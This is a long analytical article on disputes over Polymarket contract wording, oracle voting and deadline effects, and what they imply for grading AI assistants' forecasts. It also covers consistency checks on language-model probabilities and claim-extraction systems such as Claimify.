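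The third dispute was about the deadline rather than the wording. The contract was about whether Strategy, a company known for its large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026. The Defiant reported that more than $60 million had been traded and that traders had challenged two proposals to resolve the contract as "No". According to Liu and colleagues, the sale took place before the deadline but was made public only afterwards. The Block reports that the contract resolved as "No" after a UMA vote. A forecaster who had correctly worked out the company's plans and gave a 90% chance of a sale would have a squared error of 0.81, instead of the 0.01 they would have had if the contract had resolved as "Yes".

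Researchers also have to choose between the date of an event and the date of its disclosure. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, dates each event by the first web report that satisfies the contract's rules. The Strategy sale would probably count as a June event under that method. The method makes sense for studying how prices respond to news, but it would be a strange way to grade someone's understanding of a company. The headcount version of the hiring prediction avoids the problem because it specifies the month to be measured separately from the last acceptable publication date.

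### Which contracts end in dispute

Famous cases don't show how common disputes are or what kinds of contract attract them. In *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) collected 802,863 resolved Polymarket contracts listed between January 2023 and May 2026, and could check the dispute history of 529,408. Traders had challenged 1,634 of these (0.31%) at least once.

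The disputed contracts in the study accounted for 8.6% of trading by value, so on average each had about 30 times as much trading as an undisputed one. Polymarket defends itself with a figure similar to the study's share of contracts disputed. In Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*, a company spokeswoman says that only 0.2% of contracts lead to a UMA vote. Part of the difference in trading may come from the disputes themselves, because trading continues during a dispute, when people are betting on the vote. Yang Chen reported this continued trading during the Iran case in *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*.

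The share of contracts that traders dispute varies with the source that settles them:

| What settles the contract | Contracts | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Price feed on a blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Sports official | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial-market data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| The contract's description alone | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
| Entertainment references, such as box-office trackers | 475 | 3.79% |

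Disputes are generally rarest where the source reports a number or an official result, and more common where somebody has to interpret media coverage. For contracts on whether a public figure or outlet would mention a keyword, the dispute rate was 1.64%. The rates in the top and bottom rows of the table are uncertain because they are based on about 3 and 18 disputes. The difference between sports officials and descriptions is much more reliable because it is based on roughly 320 and 840.

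A contract can be impossible to forecast properly if it doesn't name the source that will settle it. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of AI forecasters on the exchange Kalshi, excluded a contract about the top AI model because its rules didn't specify which ranking would count. Popular rankings can disagree on the same day. An assistant that predicts which company will have "the best model" next year also leaves the ranking unspecified.

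### Wording and disputes in matched contracts

Mahrous and Di Pietro compared each disputed contract with up to four undisputed ones that had the same main topic, quarter and type of source. Without this matching, the comparison would mostly show differences between politics and sport. The sample had 1,634 disputed contracts and 6,520 matches. Within the matched groups, they looked for differences in how the rules were written.

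The most stable difference between disputed and undisputed markets was reading difficulty, measured by the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which uses sentence and word length to estimate how many years of US schooling a reader needs. Each additional grade went with 23% higher odds of a dispute (95% interval 14% to 34%). From the average rate of 0.31%, five extra grades would put the risk at about 0.9%. However, the formula doesn't measure vagueness, so a short word like "suit" counts as easy to read even when people disagree about what qualifies as one.

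Contracts with at least one clause about edge cases, such as postponement, cancellation or an unavailable source, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute. Among those contracts, the ones that covered possible problems more fully had much lower odds (a ratio of 0.25). Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest that contract writers add these clauses when they expect trouble, so the presence of a clause is a sign that the contract is risky.

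The matched design can't show that shorter sentences and more edge cases prevent disputes, as Mahrous and Di Pietro say, because it holds constant only the topic, the quarter and the type of source. Consider two political contracts from the same quarter, one on whether a parliament will pass a named bill and one on whether two countries will make peace. The second needs longer and more difficult rules because peace is harder to define, and it would still be hard to define if those rules were rewritten in short sentences.

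Trading volume could also explain part of the link between readability and disputes. In their separate analysis of trading, contracts that were harder to read or covered edge cases more fully tended to have higher volume. Traders have more reason to object when more money is at stake, and the matching doesn't control for volume because it uses only what was known when Polymarket listed the contract.

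Their analysis of trading also shows that comparing contracts by their wording can be very misleading. Among contracts about the same event, those with vague phrases such as "significant" or "credible reporting" appeared to attract more than 500 times as much trading. But the phrases were part of standard text that appeared almost exclusively on the most heavily traded contract for an event. When the researchers compared only contracts with the same structure, those with vague phrases attracted about 1.2 times as much trading, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

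An experiment would be more convincing. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest deliberately varying the features of contracts, but a platform may hesitate to do this with customers' money at stake. An evaluator of AI statements could run such an experiment cheaply by randomly assigning judges different versions of the same criteria and counting how often the judges disagree.

### Can a model see a dispute coming?

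Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could predict disputes from the rules alone. They showed four models the rules and dates of 549 disputed contracts and 549 randomly chosen undisputed ones, along with twelve solved examples. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It identified 186 of the 549 disputed contracts and wrongly flagged 109 of the 549 undisputed ones.

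Wen and colleagues conclude that clear wording plays no decisive role and that disputes arise mainly from developments in the outside world, such as conflicting reports. This is largely compatible with the finding on readability because that effect is small. In a test where half of the contracts are disputed, a contract one grade harder to read than average would have about a 55% chance of being disputed. An association of that size can be real and still predict disputes only slightly better than chance. The researchers also didn't measure outside developments, so their explanation is a plausible guess.

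One of the paper's results suggests that the rules contain more information than the headline figure implies. GPT-4o was right only 40% of the time, which is far too low to be bad luck with 1,098 contracts. Reversing all its answers would have given 60% accuracy, higher than the best model's. GPT-4o was apparently using relevant information in the text but interpreting it wrongly.

Mahrous and Di Pietro's statistical model did better. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, it rated the disputed one riskier 78% of the time. If the risk scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, that corresponds to about 71% accuracy on a balanced test like the one Wen and colleagues used. But the model was trained on hundreds of thousands of contracts, and it also used the topic, the type of source and the planned duration. The language models were given twelve examples and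 no training for the task, and all date from 2025 or earlier.

Both studies find that nobody can yet reliably predict which individual contracts will be disputed. Of the 5% of contracts that Mahrous and Di Pietro scored as riskiest, about 1.7% ended in dispute, and these made up only 27% of all disputes. A similar score for AI predictions could help an evaluator decide which criteria need a second reader, but a low score wouldn't show that a sentence has only one fair reading.

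### AI judges and the vote

Models did much better at predicting how UMA would rule once a dispute had begun. Wen and colleagues asked five models to search the web for the outcomes of 259 disputed contracts that had since resolved, and told them to use only information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times, and the majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA's ruling in 232 cases (89.6%), and the weakest model matched it in 71%.

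There are several reasons to be careful with the 89.6%. Telling a model to ignore later information doesn't guarantee that it will. Even if it does, it could find the contract's price during the dispute, which reflects what traders expect the voters to decide. Some disputes may have been about premature proposals, where the right answer became obvious with time. The paper doesn't report how often a model would have matched UMA by giving the same answer every time.

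The larger problem is that Wen and colleagues treat UMA's ruling as the truth. Suppose every contract had a correct answer of yes or no, and the voters got 13 of the 259 (5%) wrong. DeepSeek would then have been right 95% of the time if it disagreed with all 13 wrong rulings, and 85% of the time if it agreed with them all. A contract like the one on Zelenskyy's suit may have no correct answer, in which case a match shows only that the model can guess how the voters interpreted the word "suit".

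*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) gave three small or older models the same search results for 1,189 ordinary questions from Kalshi, whose own staff decide outcomes. The best model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4% of the time. When the models debated, accuracy fell to about 76%, because confident but wrong models persuaded models that had been right.

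The two tests used different models, and Kota's could read at most ten sources from a single search, which may explain why accuracy was lower on ordinary questions than on disputed ones. Bosse and colleagues built an automated resolver that used more capable agents and purpose-written questions, and it made errors in only about 5% of cases.

In Kota's test, all three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. The overall figure implies that the weighted vote was right on only about 71% of the rest. An evaluator could accept the models' answers when they agree with high confidence and send the other questions to people. But the models' errors were moderately to strongly correlated, so they could agree because they all misread a vague sentence the same way.

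### Judges who hold a stake

The people who settle Polymarket's disputes may have bet on the result. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) describes a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of blockchain data that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one in five disputes, at least one voter had money on the outcome. One prominent voter, known as "Scout", admitted to regularly voting on contracts in which he or she held positions, and argued that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". Scout has a point, because traders with money at stake have usually read the rules closely, but they also have a reason to interpret those rules in their own favour.

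The financial incentive to manipulate a vote can be large. Liu and colleagues describe how an attacker could wait until an outcome looks certain, buy contracts on the losing side when they cost almost nothing, and then push the vote towards that side. Someone who bought 500,000 contracts at 2 cents would risk $10,000 for a payout of $500,000. In March 2025, a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April resolved as yes, although according to Liu and colleagues the countries had not yet reached a qualifying agreement. UMA's rules define the winning vote as the correct outcome, so the system has no independent check on it.

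Honest voters can also go along with a wrong answer. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, points out that UMA gives voters an incentive to agree with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. This works well when the truth is obvious, because voters expect each other to vote for it, but on an ambiguous contract the safest vote may be whatever the largest holders want. When the survey appeared, five accounts controlled 45.6% of the votes.

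According to CTech, one losing trader in the Iran dispute calculated that seven holders had 50.3% of the voting power and all voted yes, and concluded that they had effectively decided the contract. But by The Block's figures, more than 99% of the votes cast by June 17 were for yes. If that share held to the end, about 98% of the other votes were also for yes, so the outcome would have been the same without the seven. It's unclear from the vote, though, how many of the smaller holders were following the larger ones. NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт* (2026) puts the number of voters at 565 and mentions at least three accounts that both bet on yes and voted for it. Those three could be a tiny or a large part of the vote, depending on how many tokens they held.

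AI companies that graded their own assistants' predictions would be in a similar position. They would know the subject and the rules well but would benefit from reading the predictions generously. A language model trained to imitate UMA's rulings could also reproduce any bias in them, while seeming neutral because it had no money at stake.

### What carries over to AI statements

An assistant's predictions can have all three kinds of gap too. The figures on sources support naming a published number where one exists, though they don't prove that doing so prevents disputes.

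Polymarket's dispute rate doesn't apply to statements made in a chat, because those have no resolution rules. Polymarket's contracts have written rules, and many cover sports results or short-term prices. The 21% of events left without an outcome in Lehner and colleagues' study is probably a better guide for vague statements.

A lack of disputes is also weak evidence that the wording was clear, because a challenge costs money. Ignoring any reward for a successful challenge, a trader who would gain $100 if it succeeded and lose the $750 bond if it failed would profit on average only if the chance of success were above 88%. If the gain were $10,000, the threshold would be 7%. Traders will therefore leave many ambiguous small contracts alone and challenge some large ones whose rules are fairly clear. Half of the contracts in Mahrous and Di Pietro's data had less than about $3,500 in total trading.

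Traders can make money by finding a second fair reading of a market's question, but nobody has that incentive with an assistant's "significantly", so an evaluator needs another way to find such readings. One option is to pay reviewers, before the outcome is known, for each plausible reading they find that could change how the prediction resolves. For the hiring prediction, a reviewer would probably notice within minutes that hiring could be measured by job advertisements or by headcount. Polymarket has to pay somebody, and usually picks one side even when both have a good case. An evaluator can instead score both readings or annul the question.

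## The same event under different deadlines and rules

Polymarket's contracts also show how much a forecast can depend on its deadline. On February 21, 2026, the contract on a US strike on Iran by February 28 traded at 0.20, the one with a March 31 deadline at 0.63, and the one with a December 31 deadline at 0.75. The prices are consistent because a strike by February 28 would also count for the later deadlines.

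The US struck on February 28, so all three contracts paid out. The squared error was 0.64 for the first price, 0.14 for the second and 0.06 for the third. The same traders, with the same information, had an error about ten times larger on the shortest deadline than on the longest. If an assistant had said "probably soon" on the day of these prices and an evaluator had read that as 70%, the forecast would have been 50 points above the traders' price for the one-week deadline and 5 points below their price for the end of the year.

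### Separating whether from when

*Whether Is Not When* treats all the prices in a deadline ladder as one forecast of the event's date. The price for the last deadline, written π, is the probability that the event happens by then. Dividing the price for an earlier deadline *d* by π gives *G*(*d*), the probability that the event happens by *d* if it happens by the last deadline. In the Iran ladder, π is 0.75 and the price for February 28 is 0.20, so *G* is 0.20/0.75, or about 0.27, for that date. For March 31, *G* is 0.84.

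The study then scores the ladder with the logarithm of the probability that the prices gave to what happened. If the event falls between two neighbouring deadlines, *d*₁ and *d*₂, the score is

$$\log_2\big[\pi\,(G(d_2)-G(d_1))\big]=\log_2\pi+\log_2\big(G(d_2)-G(d_1)\big).$$

The first term scores whether the event happens, and the second scores when. If the event never happens, the score is log₂(1 − π), with no timing term. The squared error doesn't split exactly this way, which is one reason to use the logarithmic score here.

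With only the three Iran deadlines above, the score is about −0.4 for whether the event happens and −1.9 for when it happens, so timing accounts for roughly four fifths of the penalty. The real ladder also had deadlines earlier that week, and including them would make the timing part larger.

Traders can get a large penalty even if they know something about the date, because dates are hard to predict. The study therefore compares their prices with a reference forecast that has the same π but assumes an equal chance of a strike each day, as in the earlier arithmetic example. For Iran, that reference gives about a 3% chance of a strike by February 28. Traders gave 20%, so on that day their prices contained useful information about the date.

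On average, prices contained much less information. The study found 338 ladders on geopolitical questions, and 282 of them had enough recent trading to score, for a total of 12,573 "ladder-days" (one ladder on one day). Prices carried 0.25 bits of information per ladder-day about whether the event would happen and 0.04 bits about when. Gaining one bit means giving twice as much probability to what happened. About one eighth of the information was about timing.

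That fraction is uncertain. The ladders come from only 45 storylines, such as the confrontation between the US and Iran, and the 95% interval for the timing gain includes zero. The fraction also depends on how many events never happen, because those events add nothing to the timing part and account for two thirds of the ladder-days. On the remaining third, prices carried 0.11 bits of information about timing.

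Nearly all the timing information came from days when traders already thought the event was more likely than not. Even then, they could be badly wrong about the date. In mid-January, the contract for a strike on Iran by January 31 reached 0.78, but it resolved as false. The February 28 contract traded near 0.6 at the end of January but fell to 0.07 the day before the strike.

### Why high accuracy can hide missed events

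In March 2025, Polymarket reported that its prices were 90.4% accurate one month before resolution, counting a price as correct if the price was on the right side of 0.5. But 74% of the platform's yes-or-no markets had resolved as "No" by September 2026, so someone with no forecasting skill could have been right that often by always answering "No".

*Whether Is Not When* recommends also reporting recall, the share of markets resolving "Yes" whose price was at least 0.5 beforehand. One week before the strike on Iran, 25 contracts in the ladder were still trading. The seven with deadlines before the strike resolved "No", and traders had priced all of them below 0.5. Of the 18 that resolved "Yes", only eight were priced above 0.5. Accuracy was therefore 60% (15 of 25) and recall 44% (8 of 18).

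Accuracy also depends on how many deadlines the platform lists. If Polymarket had listed 20 more deadlines that fell before the strike, all priced below 0.5, accuracy would have been 78%, even though no forecast would have improved. Recall would have stayed at 44%, but it also depends on which deadlines the platform lists. Ten more deadlines after the strike, all priced above 0.5, would have raised it to 64%.

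Counting each event once avoids this problem. For each of 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, the study used only the most heavily traded contract that the event resolved as "Yes". One day before the first news report, the price was at least 0.5 for 56% of the events whose contracts were already trading. For 51 scheduled central-bank decisions, the figure was 100%. The result still depends on which contract is chosen. The median price on that day was 0.10 for contracts that expired within a day of the event and 0.78 for those with at least 90 days left.

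Recall doesn't count false alarms, so someone who always answers "Yes" gets 100%. The study therefore also tested prices as warnings that an event would happen within seven days. Using the price of the first contract expiring at least seven days later as the probability gave a Brier score of 0.062. Using the whole ladder to estimate the probability for exactly seven days improved the score to 0.033.

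An event followed within a week of 3.9% of ladder-days, so forecasting 3.9% every time would have scored 0.038. The single contract's price was therefore a worse seven-day forecast than a constant guess, even if it was a good forecast for its own, later deadline.

### Similar contracts on different platforms

The rules can also differ between platforms. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) looked for matching contracts among more than 100,000 events on ten prediction markets between 2018 and August 2025. For each event, they retrieved the 20 most similar listings from other platforms, then used a language model to compare the rules and determine which outcomes would make each contract pay. Two contracts are equivalent if they pay in the same outcomes. One is a subset of the other if it pays in only some of the outcomes in which the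 other pays. For example, a contract on J.D. Vance winning the presidency is a subset of one on a Republican winning it.

About 6% of events had a related listing on another platform. Even equivalent contracts typically differed in price by 2 to 4%, after allowing for trading costs. Gebele and Matthes attribute these gaps mainly to practical obstacles. A trader can buy "Yes" on one platform and "No" on the other, but the money stays tied up until the contracts resolve. Prices can therefore differ by a few cents even when the contracts mean the same thing.

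The best-measured example of two contracts with different rules comes from the 2024 US presidential election. Polymarket's contract on Donald Trump would pay out if the television networks called the race for him, while Kalshi's would pay out if he was inaugurated. Before election night, the two prices differed by about 3 cents on average, and by as much as 7 cents for sustained periods.

Gebele and Matthes say the difference in rules is a primary source of this gap, but the evidence is weak. The average gap of 3 cents is no larger than the usual gap between equivalent contracts. The chance that a declared winner won't be inaugurated eleven weeks later is perhaps 1%, which would justify a difference of only half a cent for a candidate with even odds.

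The difference in rules should have made Polymarket's contract slightly more expensive than Kalshi's, because Trump could have won on election night and never taken office. But the guaranteed profit that Gebele and Matthes describe comes from buying "Yes" on Polymarket and "No" on Kalshi, which works only when Polymarket's contract is cheaper. The rules therefore can't explain that price gap.

Rules probably matter more for contracts on New York's highest temperature. Kalshi uses a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket uses one at LaGuardia Airport, and the two often record different temperatures. Both the software and a human checker classified these contracts as equivalent. Only a later comparison of the rules and outcomes revealed the mistake. An evaluator could just as easily miss the difference between two sources of hiring data.

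The paper gives no price gap for the temperature contracts, so it doesn't show how much different rules change prices. *Two Models of Event Finality* (2026) notes that a matched comparison of Polymarket and Kalshi still requires blind judgments of the contracts' terms. Until someone makes that comparison, evaluators who use market prices as a benchmark shouldn't read much into a difference of 3 or 4 points between an assistant's probability and a price.

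### Models that contradict themselves

Prices within Polymarket's ladders are rarely inconsistent. A later deadline was more than 2 cents cheaper than an earlier one on only 0.6% of ladder-days, and traders can profit from correcting such an error. Nobody makes similar corrections when a language model answers related questions in separate conversations.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns ten rules of probability into tests for contradictions between forecasts. For example, the probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to 100%, and two wordings of the same question must get the same answer. If one event implies another, the first can't be more likely than the second, so an event can't be less likely to happen by a later deadline than by an earlier one.

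The researchers asked models each question separately and calculated the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. If a model gives probability *p* to a claim and *q* to its negation, that profit is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

The profit is zero when *p* and *q* sum to 1. Answers of 50% and 60% give a profit of 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing the test. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by 10 points, but they give a profit of 0.057. The 89% answer implies an 11% chance that the claim is false, while the 1% answer implies a 1% chance, which is a much bigger disagreement than between 50% and 60%.

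OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation test in more than half of cases and the implication test in 18 to 27%. These tests are useful because they don't require waiting for outcomes. Models with fewer contradictions also tended to have better Brier scores, although for the negation test this held on only one of the two question sets. A model can also pass several tests with uninformative forecasts, such as 50% for every question.

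Newer models still give inconsistent probabilities. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with web search on questions from ForecastBench. The probabilities for a claim and its negation should sum to 100%, but the sum was typically off by about 22 points (an average squared error of 0.047). For sets of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the sum was typically off by 47 points.

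The model did better on nested questions, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1% or at least 5%. The average violation between neighbouring questions was 1.9 points, counting pairs in the right order as zero. If a typical violation was 10 points, about one pair in five was in the wrong order.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give examples from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered each question in a separate chat:

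| First question | Answer | Second question | Answer | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Russia hold 70% or more of Donbass when October 2026 ends? | 60% | Will it hold 75% or more? | 80% | Second no higher than first |
| Will conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% | Equal |
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | 35% | Will it not do so? | 88% | Sum to 100% |
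| Will courts block restrictions on postal voting before the 2028 election? | 30% | Will courts strike them down? | 35% | Second no higher than first |

Filbry and colleagues tested three models on ten scenarios for each of three rules. For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the scenarios produced a contradiction. This overstates how often the contradictions were serious, because even a one-point difference counted, and a set of six nested questions failed if any two answers were in the wrong order. The models also answered at a setting that adds randomness, so some contradictions could have disappeared on a second attempt.

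Randomness explains only part of the inconsistency in models' probabilities. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B about the next day's return on various stocks, and 95% of its answers were identical in all five attempts. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked 14 separate questions about different combinations of them. In one case, the model gave 40% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined, instead of 78.33%.

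Their measure of incoherence is the smallest adjustment to a model's answers that would remove every contradiction. On average, the largest change to any one answer was about 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2, the worst of the 15 models. Models with fewer contradictions were usually more accurate, but accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216.

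Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar added notes such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", or told the model that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Some remarks increased its incoherence about tenfold, though only to around 2 points on this measure. Framing can affect decisions as well as forecasts. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that models often needed a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the choice as a bet, even though the payoffs were identical. The strongest model showed little of this effect.

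### Which shifts are the model's fault

A forecast can change because the question has changed or because the forecaster is incoherent, and only the second is a fault. The Iran prices rose from 0.20 to 0.75 because a later deadline gives a strike more time to happen. Gemini's answer rose from 3% to 10% when the wording changed from "at least 1,000 deaths" to "four figures", even though both mean the same thing.

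New information can cause both kinds of shift. Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B a headline about the company, which could reasonably change its probabilities. But the headline also made its answers contradict each other more, and new information can't justify that.

Some questions that researchers treat as equivalent are arguably different. Filbry and colleagues expected models to give the same probability whether they were asked if courts would "block" voting restrictions or "strike down" the same restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so blocking should be at least as likely. Qwen 2.5 gave 70% for blocking and 60% for striking down, which is consistent if the questions differ in this way. Gemini gave 30% for blocking and 35% for striking down, which is inconsistent whether or not the questions are equivalent.

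One of their negation pairs has a similar problem. The first question is whether Elon Musk will "be removed" as head of Tesla before 2027, and the second is whether he will still hold the job on January 1, 2027. If he resigned, both answers could be no, so a coherent forecaster could give probabilities that sum to less than 100%. Yuan and colleagues reduced this risk by having a language model check their question sets and then reviewing 50 approved sets of each type by hand, in which they found no errors.

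When the logical relationship between claims is certain, contradictory forecasts reveal miscalibration before the outcomes are known. Suppose that a model's probabilities for a claim and its negation sum to 123% on average, as they did for the Taiwan question. Its average forecast is then 61.5%, but exactly half of these statements will come true whatever happens, so its forecasts are 11.5 points too high on average.

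Because the two answers contradict each other, the evaluator's choice between them also affects the score. Gemini's first answer gives a 35% chance of a blockade, and its second implies 12%. If there is no blockade, the squared error is 0.12 for the first and 0.01 for the second. So when an evaluator turns an assistant's sentence into a question and asks the assistant for a probability, phrasing the question negatively may change the answer.

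Coherent answers can still be wrong about the effect of a deadline. A model that gave a 60% chance of a strike on Iran by February, by March and by December would pass every deadline test, even though its answers imply no chance of a first strike after February. Only outcomes can show whether its forecasts rise by the right amount with later deadlines.

### Removing the contradictions

Asking related questions together removes most contradictions. When Filbry and colleagues asked their questions in one chat, Gemini's violation rate fell to 10%, and the smaller Gemma 4 gave contradictory answers in only one of 30 scenarios. Andrews and Sarkar found almost no incoherence when GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions at once.

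Asking related questions together can make a model's forecasts more consistent without necessarily making them better. A model that has just given a claim 35% can work out that the negation should get 65%, even if 35% was a poor forecast. Joint questioning also differs from ordinary use, where a person may ask about one deadline in a new chat. An evaluator could ask about one deadline that way first, then ask about the others.

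Making the smallest adjustment that removes a contradiction between a model's forecasts can never increase the total squared error across the related questions, but it can make the answer to the user's question less accurate. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest adjustment sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the second forecast improves but the first gets worse.

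On the ForecastBench questions, it improved GPT-5.1's Brier score by 2.8%. Yuan and colleagues got a larger improvement, 9.3%, by training a small language model to revise the forecasts after reading the reasoning behind each one. The trained model removed 82 to 90% of the inconsistency, depending on the measure. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%. Another language model, used without this training, removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse.

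The researchers suggest that reasoning helps because separate forecasts often use different evidence. For instance, the search for one question might find election polls, while the search for another finds economic data. Combining the two can produce a better forecast, but its calibration describes only the combined system, since a user who asked just one of the questions would have received the original answer.

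## Experiments on extracting claims from model answers

An assistant's predictions usually come in a long answer, mixed with facts, advice and opinions. An evaluator has to extract each prediction without changing its meaning before turning it into a question. Researchers have automated extraction for fact-checking, where most statements are about the past or present. Their methods handle facts well but discard or alter much of what a calibration test needs.

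### The usual procedure

Most systems for checking long AI answers follow some version of these steps:

1. Split the answer into sentences.
2. Select the sentences that contain something checkable.
3. Resolve ambiguity, for example by working out who "she" is.
4. Split each sentence into separate claims.
5. Add the context that each claim needs to be understood alone.
6. Look for evidence and decide whether it supports each claim.

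Claim extraction turns an answer into separate checkable statements. FActScore (2023) made the approach popular. It uses a language model to split a biography into short facts and reports the percentage that Wikipedia supports. SAFE (2024) also rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, which is called decontextualization, then checks it with Google searches. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims.

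The missing context is often elsewhere in the document. Deng, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking*, generate questions about the unclear parts of a sentence and answer them from the whole text. In their example, "Bird" becomes "California scooter sharing start-up Bird". For the hiring prediction, the equivalent question would be how large a fall counts as significant, and that information isn't in the assistant's answer.

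### Claimify, stage by stage

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduced Claimify, a system from Microsoft Research. It takes a question and an answer, splits the answer into sentences, and gives a language model each sentence along with its neighbours. The model then works through three stages.

In the selection stage, the model decides whether the sentence contains anything specific and verifiable, and removes the rest. For example, if a sentence says a neutron star spins at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, the model keeps the number and removes "mind blowing". The model makes three attempts, and the sentence goes to the next stage if at least two of them find something verifiable.

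In the disambiguation stage, the model looks for words with an unclear reference, such as "they" and "next year" in "They will update the policy next year". It also looks for grammar that allows two readings. For example, a statement that AI has advanced energy and agriculture "at Company A and Company B" could mean that it advanced both fields at each company or one field at each. The model then judges whether a group of readers who saw the question and context would probably agree on one reading. If so, it rewrites the sentence; otherwise, it sets the whole sentence aside, even if part of it is clear.

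In the decomposition stage, the model splits the sentence into claims and puts any context it has inferred in square brackets. In an answer about the Middle East, "John has called for peace" may become "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets show a fact-checker which words the model added.

Claimify set aside 3.2% of sentences as impossible to disambiguate with GPT-4o, 2.4% with DeepSeek-V3 and 5.4% with Mistral Large. These shares are low partly because Metropolitansky and Larson state in the prompt that vagueness is not ambiguity, so Claimify accepts phrases such as "the early days" and would also accept "significantly".

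Sentences without dates also pass the ambiguity check. For example, "The unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no ambiguous phrase, although a fact-checker needs to know the period. Metropolitansky and Larson acknowledge this problem but point out that setting aside every undated sentence would make the system much less useful.

### Three tests of an extracted claim

Metropolitansky and Larson test extraction in three ways. The first is entailment, meaning the claim must be true if the source text is true. If a programme requires "volunteering, summer school, or job training", it doesn't follow that it requires volunteering.

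The second is coverage. The claims should include all the verifiable information in the source and leave out the rest. From "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a good system extracts the number of stars and the number of stripes but not "iconic".

The third is decontextualization. Metropolitansky and Larson test whether missing context changes the verdict on a claim, while other researchers often ask people whether the claim makes sense alone. They write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence on both versions, and compare the results. Microsoft's blog post about the system, *Claimify*, gives the example "The World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers". The claim is easy to understand, but a fact-checker would probably call it false because the organization generally opposes barriers. The source said that the organization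 had supported them when member countries broke their obligations, which a fact-checker would probably call true.

The researchers used 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, containing 6,490 sentences. Three annotators labelled which sentences contained a factual claim, with fairly good agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 1 is perfect). The researchers compared Claimify with SAFE, VeriScore and DnD, a method that splits sentences and adds context in one prompt. The table shows the results with GPT-4o, and the results in the last column used Google searches.

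| Method | Claims extracted | Entailed by the source | Verifiable content captured | Unverifiable content left out | Passed the context test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,533 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| DnD | 29,036 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |
| SAFE | 24,185 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| VeriScore | 7,475 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |

Claimify best balances faithfulness to the source with coverage of its verifiable content. VeriScore's claims are just as faithful, but they miss 44% of that content. The selection stage contributes most to Claimify's coverage score, which fell from 83.7 to 54.4 without that stage and to 75.9 without the disambiguation stage.

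Some of the differences between methods are too small to mean much. GPT-4o both extracted the claims and judged them, and when the researchers checked 80 of its entailment verdicts, they disagreed with five (6%), which is more than the gap between Claimify and SAFE. The coverage test also left out sentences Claimify had set aside, so Claimify lost no points for dropping them.

Even Claimify's claims often lacked important context. Adding that context changed the verdict for 11.5% of them, with 6.5% no longer supported and 5.0% newly supported.

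### How splitting changes the score

Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, measured the effect of context on biographies written by 12 language models. They checked each short claim twice, once as a bare fragment and once with context added. The verdict changed for 19.11% of claims, from false to true for 16.25% and from true to false for 3.26%. (These parts add up to 19.51%, so at least one of the figures is slightly wrong.)

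Nearly half of the changes from false to true involved replacing a pronoun. "She has appeared in several television series" became true when the software replaced "She" with "Susan Sarandon". A claim that "the sitcom" had starred Matthew Perry changed from true to false once the software named the sitcom. Among Claimify's claims, by contrast, slightly more lost support than gained it, probably because Claimify had already replaced most of the pronouns.

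Added context can be wrong too. The software gave one wrestler another wrestler's real name, and the checker then rejected the true claim that he had begun a wrestling career. DnDScore, the method that Wanner and her co-authors propose, gives the checker the claim with and without the added context but asks it to verify only the shorter version. With this method, the checker judged the claim about the wrestler correctly.

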